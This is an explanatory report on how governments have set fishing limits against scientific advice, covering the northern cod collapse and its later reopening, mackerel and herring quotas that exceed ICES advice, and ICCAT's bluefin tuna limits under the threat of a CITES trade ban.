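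His aim also left no margin for error. If the stock was smaller than the scientists thought, a catch meant to hold it steady would shrink it. Even if the stock's total weight held steady, the number of breeding fish could fall, because few of the cod born in 1983 and 1984 had survived to replace the older spawners.

Still, Siddon had some reason to hesitate. The scientists had just admitted to a very large error, and he could not know whether their new estimate was any better. On 12 February he appointed a panel to find out.

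### What the Harris panel asked for

Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University in Newfoundland, chaired the seven-member panel. Its members included a British government fisheries scientist, an oceanographer, a director of the fishermen's union and Lee Alverson, who had led the earlier outside review. Siddon asked the panel to examine the scientific advice since 1977 and suggest better methods. At public hearings in Newfoundland, Labrador and Halifax, the panel heard 78 presentations, most from inshore fishermen who said nobody had listened to their warnings.

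The panel checked the new assessment by running the Canadian data through other methods at a British government laboratory in Lowestoft. The department had estimated fishing mortality at 0.44. The other methods gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.62. The lowest used only the trawlers' catch rates, and the highest used only the research survey. Harris and his colleagues concluded that the true rate was at least 0.45. By the formula used earlier, a rate of 0.45 means the fleets were catching about 33% of the full-sized cod each year, twice the intended share.

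They then projected the stock forward under four policies, assuming in turn that the current fishing mortality rate was 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. One policy held the catch at 200,000 tonnes a year. If the current rate was 0.35, fishing mortality would fall to 0.18 by 1994 as the stock grew. If it was 0.55, the stock would shrink and fishing mortality would rise to 0.67. A limit of 200,000 tonnes was therefore safe only if the current rate was 0.35, which the panel thought unrealistic.

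In its final report of February 1990, the panel asked the government to cut fishing mortality to 0.30 or less at once, and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. That meant catching about 24% of the full-sized cod a year at first, and later about 16%. The panel said it proposed two steps because an immediate drop to 0.20 would have "particularly drastic" social and economic effects, so it had already allowed for jobs in its advice. It doubted that a limit of 190,000 tonnes for 1990 would stop the spawning stock from declining.

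Harris also wrote that there was no "immediate threat to the survival" of the stock. He expected fishing at the lower rate to eventually allow a catch of at least 300,000 tonnes a year. A minister could read this as a warning of a slow decline that left time to act.

The government released the report on 30 March 1990 and accepted most of its 29 recommendations, but it refused three:

- It would not lower the limit for 1990 again, because of the additional hardship. It pointed out that it had already cut the limit by 25% since 1988.
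- It would not set up a joint management board with Newfoundland. The federal government set catch limits and licensed fishermen, while the province licensed fish plants and had a large say in who acquired boats. The panel feared that each new plant or boat would add to the pressure for a higher limit. The government replied that it already consulted the province.
- It would not claim control of the cod beyond the 200-mile line without other countries' consent, which it considered contrary to international law.

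By then an outside panel that included an industry representative had confirmed the new estimate and thought it might even be too optimistic, so the government could no longer object that nobody had checked it. To soften the cuts it had made, the government announced C$130 million of short-term help in 1989 and a five-year programme of C$584 million in May 1990, part of it for older workers who lost their jobs when plants closed.

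### Softer advice for 1991

The next decision is harder to call an override. The Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee (CAFSAC), made up of department scientists, reviewed the assessments and issued the formal advice. Its *Advice on the Management of Groundfish Stocks* (1990) concluded that even the 1989 assessment had been too optimistic, and put the stock at close to 800,000 tonnes and fishing mortality among the older cod at slightly over 0.50.

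The same scientists nevertheless advised that the state of the spawning stock did not require an immediate return to F0.1. They expected the breeding stock to shrink in 1990 and 1991 even at that rate, but they were counting on the cod born in 1986. They estimated that group at about 475 million fish, one and a half times the recent average, and expected it to mature in 1993. They offered four catches for 1991, all of which they considered biologically acceptable:

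| Option | Catch (tonnes) | Expected growth in the stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| F0.1 target | 100,000 | 115,000 |
| 50% rule | 150,000 | 65,000 |
| Twice the target rate | 170,000 | 45,000 |
| No growth | 215,000 | 0 |

The 1991 limit of 190,000 tonnes was nearly double the F0.1 catch but within the range the scientists had accepted. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that the committee of industry and government representatives advising the minister dropped the F0.1 option because the scientists saw no need to return to that level at once. The committee instead debated limits of 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes, with little information about the risk of each.

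CAFSAC had also shown its draft results to that committee "to consult with the trade" before finalising the advice. Several more meetings with the industry about northern cod followed. This gave the industry a chance to soften the advice before the minister saw it, but it is not evidence that the scientists changed any figure. Their hope for the fish born in 1986 could explain the advice even if the industry applied no pressure.

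### European boats beyond the 200-mile line

A small share of the northern cod was outside Canada's 200-mile zone, mostly on an edge of the Grand Bank called the Nose. NAFO, the international body for those waters, had banned cod fishing there since 1986, but Spanish and Portuguese boats kept fishing. The European Community argued that it had a right to fish in international waters and that its boats had done so for centuries. It also argued that a ban made no sense while Canada was fishing the same stock inside its own zone.

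John Crosbie, by then the fisheries minister, blamed the Europeans in a letter to the Globe and Mail in February 1992. The historian Graham Taylor quotes him as writing that Canada had made its decisions "based on scientific advice", while the Spanish and Portuguese fleets caught everything they could. His claim about Canada is hard to reconcile with the 1989 limit, which was above the advised level.

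The foreign catch was large for such a small part of the stock's range. Canada estimated it at 48,900 tonnes in 1991, more than a quarter of the total, and attributed 41,900 tonnes to European Community boats. The Community officially reported about 40% less. Harris was angry enough to suggest sending Canadian trawlers to the Nose to make the European fishery less profitable.

European fishing made the overfishing worse and meant that a Canadian limit could not control the whole catch, but it does not explain the size of the Canadian limit. Canadian boats alone caught about 120,000 tonnes in 1991, more than the F0.1 catch of 100,000 tonnes. In 1988 they took 242,000 of the 269,000 tonnes caught.

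### The closure

In December 1991 the government set the limit for 1992 at 185,000 tonnes. Over the winter, Canadian and foreign crews caught less cod, and the fish were smaller. From January to April, European Community boats took 6,900 tonnes on the Nose, compared with 21,600 in the same months of 1991, although about as many boats were fishing. On 24 February Crosbie cut the limit to 120,000 tonnes, which in effect ended the offshore season but let the traditional inshore fishery continue without a catch limit.

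Canada then asked NAFO's Scientific Council, which included scientists from Europe, Russia, Japan, the United States and elsewhere, to check its data. The scientists met in early June and agreed that the stock had declined rapidly and was at or near its lowest recorded level. Estimates of the spawning biomass ranged from 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier.

Crosbie closed the northern cod fishery on 2 July 1992, initially for two years. It had supported about 31,000 jobs, directly or indirectly, nine-tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. About 19,000 fishermen and plant workers needed emergency payments, which began at C$225 a week. In September the European Community agreed not to fish the stock in 1993.

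The two-year term came with a department projection that, without fishing, the spawning biomass would grow more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. According to Hutchings and colleagues, this implied growth of 126 to 200% a year, whereas published studies of northern cod implied 9 to 19%. At 19%, even a biomass of 110,000 tonnes, the higher estimate, would have grown to only about 156,000 in two years. The commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

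### Did the department hide its doubts?

Hutchings and colleagues published their criticism of the department in 1997. They argued that scientists inside a political body cannot debate uncertainty openly, and that Canada should consider an independent organisation for fisheries science. Newspapers covered the dispute through the summer, according to *Battle over fisheries policy*, an article from the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

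Their best evidence dates from 1986. That November George Winters, who headed another of the department's divisions in Newfoundland, told CAFSAC that it had been overestimating the cod stock since 1977 because it relied too heavily on trawlers' catch rates. CAFSAC agreed that its past estimates had been too high and calculated that the F0.1 catches should have been 30 to 70% lower than it had advised. But it called the uncertainty "not unusual" for a cod stock and repeated its earlier account of how much the stock had grown.

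The inshore fishermen's critique, written that year by Memorial University biologists, reached much the same conclusion. The department dismissed it and did not tell the public that its own committee shared the biologists' main concerns. Hutchings and colleagues grant that the unusually high survey result of autumn 1986 may have persuaded officials that the problem had gone away.

They also describe a department scientist who told a newspaper in 1995 that overfishing alone had destroyed the cod stocks and that seals and the environment had nothing to do with it. The department reprimanded him in writing for contradicting its official report on the stocks.

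Doubleday answered these charges before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans. He said that the critics had quoted documents selectively and that their examples did not stand up to scrutiny. He also said that nobody in the 1980s, including in Europe and the United States, published the kind of risk analysis that they accused the department of omitting. He reported finding only one reprimand in the files. In that case, he said, the scientist had misdescribed the paper discussed in the interview, and ten of the fourteen studies cited in the scientist's defence appeared a year or more after the reprimand.

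That leaves four studies that were available at the time and that the scientist could reasonably have had in mind. Neither side was neutral, since Doubleday had chaired CAFSAC for part of the 1980s and Hutchings had published research that blamed fishing for the collapse. Doubleday also told the committee that nobody had ever asked him to alter data or advice. But the critics mainly complained about doubts that never reached the public, and a department can withhold doubts without changing any figures.

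The minister had the figure of 125,000 tonnes for 1989 and openly chose a higher one, so secrecy does not explain that year's limit. The charge of secrecy applies more to the years before, when an open debate might have exposed the overestimate sooner, and to the advice for 1991, when the risks of each option were unclear. The Tyee's *DFO Critiqued by Scientists* (2023) reports a similar complaint from another group of researchers, who were urging the department to change how it handles scientific information and passes it to decision makers.

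### Fishing, cold water or hunger

The NAFO scientists who met in June 1992 could not say why the stock had fallen so fast. Evidence that fishing was to blame includes the fishing rate, which had been at least double the target since 1977. In 1990 CAFSAC thought that the rate had roughly doubled again during the 1980s. Crews also dumped unwanted fish that never appeared in the catch records. A neighbouring stock, in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, collapsed at about the same time. The scientists who assessed it in 1995 concluded that heavier fishing was the most likely cause, and that seals and cold water were unlikely to be the main cause.

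Those who blame the environment for the decline point to cold water. The bottom layers off Labrador and Newfoundland had been cooling since the mid-1980s, and temperatures off northern and eastern Newfoundland were below normal in 1991. The cold might have killed cod, slowed their growth or driven them elsewhere. The evidence for a food shortage is weaker. Emery lists heavy fishing of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, as a possible cause, but gives no figures for how scarce capelin had become. The NAFO scientists thought that harp seals, which numbered at least three million, had probably contributed to the decline but could not account for it.

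The department's figures were consistent with both explanations. In 1990 the department estimated the stock at about 800,000 tonnes and expected the stock to replace a catch of 215,000 tonnes a year. The fleets took 219,000 tonnes in 1990 and up to 171,000 in 1991. On those figures the stock should have been about 840,000 tonnes at the start of 1992, but that year's estimate was 520,000 to 640,000 tonnes, a shortfall of 200,000 to 320,000.

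If fishing was to blame, either the assessment was still too high and many of those fish had never existed, or crews had caught them without reporting it. The environmental explanation was that the fish had died or moved away. The NAFO scientists found that the fleets had taken more young cod in 1990 than anyone had estimated, which supports the fishing explanation, but they did not say that this accounted for all the missing fish.

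Doubleday told the Commons committee that two later reviews had each found several causes of the decline, including poor fishing practices, less productive stocks, optimistic science and limits that were too high. Cashin, who had lobbied against the cuts in 1989, led one of the reviews. The evidence suggests that fishing was a larger cause than cold water. By 1988 the spawning biomass was already down to a quarter of its early-1960s level, and if the stock had been fished at the intended rate, it would have had many more old fish when the cold years came. Cold water could still have made the final drop steeper.

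### If the minister had followed the advice

Trevor Taylor finds it "hard to believe" that following the scientists' advice in 1989 and 1990 would have done no good, though he concedes that nobody will ever know. By a rough calculation, if the total catch had matched the F0.1 figures in the first table, the fleets would have taken about 128,000 tonnes less in 1989, 94,000 less in 1990 and 71,000 less in 1991. The total, 293,000 tonnes, is roughly half the estimated weight of the stock in 1992.

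Some of those fish would have died of other causes, while the survivors would have grown and spawned. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, the stock in 1992 would have been about 50% larger. The F0.1 catch would have been around 75,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. That might have kept a small fishery open, but it would have been less than a third of the 1988 catch.

Even this may be too hopeful. The calculation assumes that European boats would also have fished less, which a Canadian limit could not ensure. The advised figures were probably too high, since each new assessment found fewer cod than the last. If cold or hunger killed much of the stock after 1990, it would also have killed many of the fish spared by a lower limit. Trevor Taylor argues that the decline more or less stopped when the fishing did, but Graham Taylor writes that the stock seemed worse than ever as the two-year closure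 neared its end.

Following the advice in 1989 would probably have made the collapse slower and less severe, but might not have prevented it. By then the fleets had been fishing at twice the intended rate for more than a decade, mostly under limits that the scientists had supported.

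## How often do fisheries bodies exceed scientific advice today?

Each year ICES, the science body for the Northeast Atlantic, advises governments on the largest mackerel catch they should allow. Its advice sheet for 2026, *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), also lists the limits that governments set in earlier years and what their fleets caught, which is enough to measure compliance for this one stock since 1998. The percentages below are averages of the yearly figures. Where ICES advised a range, only the excess over its upper end counts.

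| Period | Years with limits above advice | Average excess of the limits | Average excess of the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2009 | 7 of 12 | 3% | 23% |
| 2010–2017 | 8 of 8 | 45% | 45% |
| 2018–2025 | 8 of 8 | 40% | 32% (to 2024) |

The catch exceeded the advice in every year from 1998 to 2024. Until 2009 the joint limits stayed fairly close to the advice, and most of the excess came from catches outside them. For 2005, ICES added 66,000 tonnes that the official returns did not account for, about 12% of the catch. In 2009 Iceland caught 116,000 tonnes under its own quota, which the joint limit did not include.

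From 2010 there was no joint limit. Each government declared its own quota, and the table uses their sum. The fleets caught about 97% of that sum, so most boats probably kept to their own governments' quotas. The excess arose because those quotas added up to far more than the advised catch. By the end of 2024 the excess had reached about 4.1 million tonnes, one and a half times the spawning biomass that ICES estimated for 2025.

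The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, estimates that catches of mackerel, blue whiting and Atlanto-Scandian herring together exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes in a decade, according to the Russian trade outlet Fishnews (*ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*). Mackerel accounts for roughly a third of that excess, by ICES's figures.

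The European Union, Britain and Norway set a North Sea herring limit of 328,556 tonnes for 2026, 14% above the 287,772 tonnes that ICES advised, according to SeafoodSource's *ICES boosts North Sea herring catch advice*. *North Sea cod quota negotiations ignore scientific advice for zero catch* (2025) reports that the same three parties agreed on a 2026 cod limit of 14,034 tonnes, although ICES had advised no catch. A percentage increase over zero can't be calculated, so a study that averages percentages would have to leave out the cod decision, one of the clearest overrides.

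In the Baltic, EU ministers raised the 2027 sprat limit by 44%, in line with the advice. They raised the central herring limit by 71%, still below the advised level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*. They refused to lower the limits on cod that boats catch by accident while fishing for other species. The European Commission had proposed cuts of 88% for western cod and 51% for eastern cod, as 24kurier.pl's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r* reports. The cod limits are only 266 and 430 tonnes, but a simple count of decisions would give them the same weight as a mackerel limit a thousand times larger.

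### The mackerel dispute

Six coastal states share the mackerel: the European Union, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia fishes for it too, mostly in international waters. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,000 in 2011, and the Faroese catch rose from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. Climate change is moving fish stocks between countries' waters, which makes it harder to agree on shares. A government that cuts its quota alone loses income now and may weaken its claim to a future share, since some of these claims are based on past catches.

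In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% below its advice for 2025 and 77% below the catch it expected in 2025. It estimated the spawning biomass at 2.74 million tonnes, below the limit reference point of 3.07 million, under which serious harm is likely. The advised catch would give the stock an even chance of being above that limit in 2027. Without any fishing, the stock would still have a 39% chance of being below it.

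On 15 December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a catch limit of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the scientific advice. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) notes "with regret" that the six coastal states had not all agreed on shares. The Faroese announcement said the limit followed ICES's principle of maximum sustainable yield, a claim that WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* calls striking.

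The claim has some basis, because 299,010 tonnes is one of the catch scenarios on ICES's own sheet. The scenario starts from the fishing mortality that gives the highest sustainable yield, an F of 0.191. Since the spawning biomass is below a trigger level of 4.12 million tonnes, the rate falls in proportion:

F = 0.191 × (2.74 / 4.12) = 0.127

That rate produces a catch of 299,010 tonnes. But the stock was also below the limit reference point, so ICES reduced the rate further, to 0.072. The four governments applied only the first reduction.

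ICES forecast that the higher catch would raise the chance of the stock being below its biomass limit in 2027 from 50% to 57%, and leave the spawning biomass about 3% smaller. These are modest effects for one year, provided the total catch stays within the limit of 299,010 tonnes. The four governments' shares came to 79.45% of that limit, or about 237,600 tonnes, and Russia declared a quota of 67,548 tonnes. Together these exceed 305,000 tonnes, before any fishing by the EU or Greenland. The EU had adopted a provisional limit of 156,921 tonnes for the first half of the year, 90% of the advised total, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*. The EU fishing industry complained that the deal rewarded countries that had inflated their quotas.

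Further talks on 5 and 6 March 2026 made no progress, according to The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*. The other governments then acted against Russia through the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in international waters. They capped Russia's catch there at 1,495 tonnes and barred their own vessels from refuelling boats that exceeded the cap or taking fish from them. The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* reports that Russia objected, but the others planned to apply the measures anyway. The EU was already turning vessels away from its ports that summer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Russia's quota was less than a quarter of the four-party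 limit, so stopping its fleet alone would not bring the total down to the advised level.

### Did the mackerel recover anyway?

ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about twice its figure for 2026, and estimated the spawning biomass at 3.2 million tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated how governments had set the 2026 limit (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

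ICES's earlier forecasts make this hard to accept. In 2025 it expected a spawning biomass in 2026 of about 2.73 million tonnes under the four-party limit and 2.78 million with no fishing at all, so the choice of limit made very little difference to that year's figure. Most of the increase must have come from more young fish than ICES expected or from revised estimates. ICES had warned that its forecast for 2027 was sensitive to such assumptions, because fish aged two and three would make up more than 40% of the spawning biomass. The better-than-expected estimate does not show that the risk the governments took was small.

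Strong called the new advice a 102% increase, while NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported an 11% cut. Both can be right if the increase is measured against the previous advice and the cut against the expected catch, as is usual in ICES's sheets. ICES would then have expected a catch of about 397,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what it had advised.

In October 2026 the six coastal states agreed to follow the scientific advice on Atlantic mackerel for 2027, but had not agreed on how to divide the quota (Fishnews, *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*). In November NEAFC adopted the same total by majority vote, with 1,765 tonnes set aside for Russia, which voted against it (Fishnews, *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*). The limit now matches the advice, but whether the catch also does will depend on the quotas that each government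 sets afterwards.

The extent of the damage from the excess catches is less certain. Researchers Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug told FiskerForum that the stock declined from 2013 to 2022 mainly because there were too few young fish, although fleets had also caught more than ICES recommended. Overfishing can still turn such a shortage into a crisis, because governments keep quotas high while the stock is producing less. In 2025, fishing mortality was about 0.29, 1.5 times the rate for maximum sustainable yield.

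ICES also revised its methods in 2025, which raised its estimate of mackerel spawning biomass by 60%, according to its *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring (WKBMACNSSH)*. Sigurjón Thórðarson, an Icelandic critic, argued in FiskerForum that the old advice had therefore been guesswork and that fleets could have caught up to 1.4 million tonnes more at the stock's peak. His argument gives some reason not to treat any single year's advice as exact. But ICES raised its reference points along with its estimate, and by the new measure the mackerel stock was still below its limit.

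The four governments have since asked ICES to evaluate a harvest control rule for the stock. They also asked what would happen if catches were consistently 10, 20 or 30% above the yearly advice, which scientists can answer in advance.

### How the northern cod limit reference point came down

Canada planned to close its northern cod fishery for two years, but the closure lasted 32, and the spawning biomass began to grow only around 2010. According to a chronology in Memorial University's *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*, a 2018 assessment found that the stock had fallen by about 30% in a year and advised minimal fishing. During the closure, the fisheries department allowed a small "stewardship" fishery, with a limit of 13,000 tonnes by 2023.

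Canada's fisheries department classes each stock as critical, cautious or healthy. The limit reference point is the boundary between critical and cautious. For northern cod, the department had based this limit on the stock's average size in the 1980s. In 2023 it rebuilt its assessment model, adding data on capelin, the cod's main prey. It then recalculated the limit from the stock size that should give the maximum sustainable yield. The new limit was lower, and the stock moved out of the critical zone.

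Paul Regular, who leads the department's assessment, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that only the interpretation of the stock had changed, not the amount of cod in the water. According to testimony to a Canadian House of Commons committee, the stock was 24% above the new line in 2024 and had been in the cautious zone since 2016. The department had officially classed it as critical as late as 2023, so the revision also changed the stock's status for past years.

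The department's main reason for the change was that the sea had become less productive for cod. Jake Rice, its former chief scientist, says that a stronger, colder Labrador Current had reduced how much the stock could grow, even without fishing. He thinks the old rebuilding target had become unattainable and that the department waited too long to revise it. He is less sure of the new threshold, and says the data do not support full confidence in any exact figure. But he is satisfied that the stock is well above the size at which low numbers would themselves limit its growth.

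The conservation charity Oceana Canada objects that the government used the new line to declare progress when there were no more fish than before. Its *Reopening northern cod fishery repeats past mistakes* says the stock was still at about 18% of its size before the collapse. Canadian law requires a rebuilding plan for a stock in the critical zone, and the government shelved its draft plan once the lower line put the cod above that zone. In The Independent's *Politicizing science* (2025), George Rose, a cod scientist who once worked for the department, called the revision "just a change in the goalposts".

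Rice and Oceana are partly answering different questions. If the sea can no longer support the old stock, a line based on the 1980s would keep the fishery closed indefinitely without rebuilding the stock. But lowering the line would mean treating the smaller stock as normal, even though heavy fishing helped create it. If conditions improve, a government used to larger catches may be slow to raise the line again. The best protection would be a rule, agreed in advance, for moving the line in either direction.

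### From 13,000 tonnes to 59,000

On 26 June 2024 Canada's fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, reopened the commercial northern cod fishery with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024). Her officials had advised against it. They gave her three options in a memo of 6 May, according to *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024), by the fishermen's union, FFAW-Unifor. *Canada’s fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal* (Dean-Simmons, 2024) quotes the memo's recommendation to keep the stewardship fishery at 13,000 tonnes. The union obtained the documents through a lawsuit against the reopening.

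In CBC News' *Ottawa shirked own guidelines when it reopened commercial cod fishery, say scientists* (2024), scientists accused the government of breaking its own rules. According to the story, which Saving Seafood (2024) reprinted in part, a briefing note assured the minister that reopening the fishery would comply with the Fisheries Act. All six of the governing party's members of parliament from the province were pressing for the reopening. In a second note, dated 9 May, a policy adviser reported the staff's concern that larger quotas and offshore boats would make a decline more likely, while the minister's political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory" (National Fisherman, *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*).

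The limit was 38% above the recommended figure, so this was an override. The documents leave little doubt about one of the motives. But the officials who made the recommendation had considered other matters as well as the science. Meanwhile, the new reference point had removed what might have been the strongest legal obstacle.

In June 2025 the next minister, Joanne Thompson, raised the limit to 38,000 tonnes. The Independent lists what various groups had asked for:

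| Group | Recommended limit for 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Oceana Canada | 12,800 |
| Oceans North (conservation) | 15,300 |
| Most commercial groups | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Atlantic Groundfish Council (large vessels) | 49,000 |
| Atlantic Fixed Gear Council | 50,000 |

The minister's limit of 38,000 tonnes was higher than most of the industry's requests. That spring's assessment had given a 56 to 71% chance that the stock would decline by 2028 even if fishing stayed at the same level. Former department scientist Noel Cadigan was among those who questioned the increase. Pique Newsmagazine's *Scientists question Ottawa more than doubling cod catch in Newfoundland and Labrador* reports that scientists were "puzzled". But the assessment also put the stock at twice the limit reference point, with a 99% chance of being above it, so a fall into the critical zone seemed much less likely than a decline.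 The minister's decision went against a warning, but it did not exceed an advised figure, because the assessment supplied only projections.

Within a year, the estimate had risen from 24% above the line to twice the line. The stock would have had to grow by about 60% to account for this, yet the department described it as stable since 2017, so most of the change must have come from revised calculations. Carey Bonnell, a fishing company executive, points to the 2023 survey, which ended about a month early, perhaps before all the cod had returned offshore. He may be right, although in 1986 a high survey result misled the assessors.

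On 12 June 2026 Thompson raised the limit again, to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) says the stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since 1992 and that the total harvest rate would be 12%. Oceana Canada (2026) replied that the department was overstating the recovery by moving its benchmarks and playing down low productivity, a shortage of older fish and a lack of food. It put the total catch, including recreational fishing and the foreign fleets' share, at more than 65,000 tonnes.

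Tyler Eddy, a scientist at Memorial University, does not expect the new limit to harm the stock. He told Forward (2026), for *In cod we trust*, that crews were taking only 5 to 7% of the stock a year. That is well below the department's 12%, but it may refer to the previous limit of 38,000 tonnes, which is about 7% of the 524,000 tonnes estimated for 2025.

Both rates are below the 16% that the government aimed for in the 1980s, although the two periods' measures of the stock may not match exactly. Harvesting at a lower rate leaves some room for error. If today's assessors were overestimating the stock by as much as their predecessors did in 1986, a planned harvest of 12% would really be about 20%. That would exceed the old target but still be below the 28% that the fleets took in 1986.

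### Exceeding advice and changing the yardstick

A study that compares limits with advice would record the 2024 decision as an override if it counted the officials' recommendation as advice. It would have no advised figure to compare with the 2025 limit. The 2026 limit would probably count as compliant, because the department classed the stock as healthy. Yet in all three years Oceana made much the same objection, that the government was treating a weak stock as a recovered one.

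Changing a reference point is not one of the four kinds of override described earlier. It resembles softening advice in advance, because both can bring the advice closer to what a government wants, but scientists may have good reasons for the change. The 2025 mackerel revision did not suit the governments that paid for the advice, since ICES then advised a 70% cut. For northern cod, the scientists revised the reference point before the fishery reopened and published their reasons, which counts in the revision's favour. But their department answers to the minister who benefited from the change, so a review by outside scientists would be more convincing than the department's own assurances.

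The position of the line matters because Canadian ministers appear to respect it. When Thompson raised the northern cod limit in 2026, she kept the commercial fishery for northern Gulf cod closed because that stock was still in the critical zone. In November an assessment recommended keeping fishing to a minimum on another weak stock, off Newfoundland's south coast. Thompson told reporters she did not expect to change the current plan because the stock could not take more pressure, according to VOCM's *Minister says it’s Unlikely South Coast Cod TAC Will Go Against the* (2026).

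## What has made fisheries bodies follow scientific advice?

In 2008, the governments in the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) set a 2009 catch limit for eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna almost 50% above their scientists' advice. The limit for 2010 was about 10% below the same advice. ICCAT manages Atlantic bluefin as two stocks, a small western one that spawns in the Gulf of Mexico and a much larger eastern one that spawns in the Mediterranean.

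### The bluefin limit of 2008

In 2006 ICCAT adopted a 15-year plan to give the eastern stock of Atlantic bluefin tuna a better than even chance of recovering to the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Its scientific committee doubted that the plan would work. ICCAT's *Report of the 2008 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2008) put the chance at about 50% if every crew obeyed the rules and young fish stayed as numerous as in the 1990s. The committee considered perfect compliance unlikely, and expected crews to keep killing some undersized fish even if inspectors enforced every rule.

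Compliance was in fact very poor. The scientists estimated that the fleets had caught about 61,000 tonnes in 2007, roughly twice the limit.

At its November 2008 meeting in Marrakech, ICCAT followed the scientific advice for the western stock of Atlantic bluefin tuna, which only a few countries fish, mainly the United States, Canada and Japan. For the eastern stock, the American delegation asked for a limit of 15,000 tonnes, the level the scientists recommended, according to NOAA (2008), the US fisheries agency. ICCAT instead lowered the limit from 28,500 tonnes to 22,000 for 2009 and 19,950 for 2010, as EUbusiness reported. A further cut would have brought it to 18,500 in 2011. The conservation union IUCN (2008) called the decision on the eastern stock "incredibly shortsighted".

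In an independent review that September, three experts had reported that ICCAT's management of eastern bluefin was widely regarded as "an international disgrace", and had urged it to suspend the fishery until members could control their fleets. The review did not persuade the delegates in Marrakech to follow the scientific advice. In 2009 a working group took up the review's recommendations and considered changes to ICCAT's 1966 treaty, including its decision-making process (ICCAT (2009)).

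### The threat of a trade ban

Before the Marrakech meeting, Japan and several other governments warned that if ICCAT failed to act, control of the fishery would pass to CITES, the treaty body that regulates trade in endangered species. The campaign group Tag-A-Giant (2008) called CITES a "highly feared adversary" of the fishing industry. In 2009 Monaco formally proposed listing the species in CITES's Appendix I, which would have banned international commercial trade in it.

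Japan bought three-quarters of the world's bluefin catch, according to Fox News' *No U.N. Love for Endangered Bluefin Tuna*. The Mediterranean fleets would have lost their main market under an international trade ban, however high ICCAT set their catch limit. In November 2009, four months before the vote on the ban, ICCAT cut the planned 2010 limit from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500.

CITES voted on the ban in Doha in March 2010. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations, records that most members of an expert panel convened by FAO supported the ban. The whole panel agreed that the tuna qualified at least for Appendix II, which allows trade with permits. Canada accepted that the stock had declined sharply, but pointed to ICCAT's new measures and argued that a listing would not stop fishing for domestic markets. Japan added that removing a species from the list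 was almost impossible. Norway tried to meet that objection with a clause that would have ended the ban after about ten years unless governments voted to keep it.

Libya then forced an immediate vote. The European Union's version, which would have delayed the ban until May 2011, lost 72 to 43. Monaco's version lost 68 to 20, with 30 abstentions. The head of CITES told reporters that once big money was involved, the "s" in science became a dollar sign (Reuters' *Trade beats conservation at U.N. wildlife talks* (2010)).

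The ban failed, but the threat of it probably produced the lower limit. ICCAT already had the scientific advice and the harsh review in 2008, when it set a limit 7,000 tonnes above the advice. The main change a year later was a formal proposal for a ban, with a date for the vote. The lower limit also helped the governments that opposed the ban, since they could argue in Doha that ICCAT was now doing its job. The higher limits did not return after the ban was defeated, and in November 2010 ICCAT set a limit of 12,900 tonnes for 2011. Supporters of a ban could have tried again at the next CITES conference, but by then ICCAT had also tightened its controls, and the European Union, whose fleets had much of the quota, had publicly supported a ban.

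### Why the bluefin came back

By 2012 the assessments suggested that the eastern stock was growing, but the scientists warned of major uncertainties (Saving Seafood, 2012). A second independent review in 2016 found that ICCAT's management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). The reviewers were now more worried about bigeye tuna. ICCAT raised the eastern bluefin catch limit in steps to 36,000 tonnes under a 2018 plan that followed its scientists' advice, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2023).

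The catch fell much more than the limit did. If the estimate for 2007 is right and the fleets later kept roughly to their quotas, they went from taking about 61,000 tonnes a year to about 13,000. Better enforcement therefore accounted for more of the reduction than the lower limit did.

The biology of eastern bluefin also helped. The 2008 assessment assumed that half of them can breed at age four, compared with age eight in the west, so young eastern fish that escape the nets join the breeding stock sooner. The numbers and range of bluefin had changed too, for reasons nobody fully understood. During the twentieth century the species disappeared from the North Sea and the Black Sea, while fleets found new grounds in the eastern Mediterranean and the central Atlantic. The scientists suspected a mixture of fishing and natural causes.

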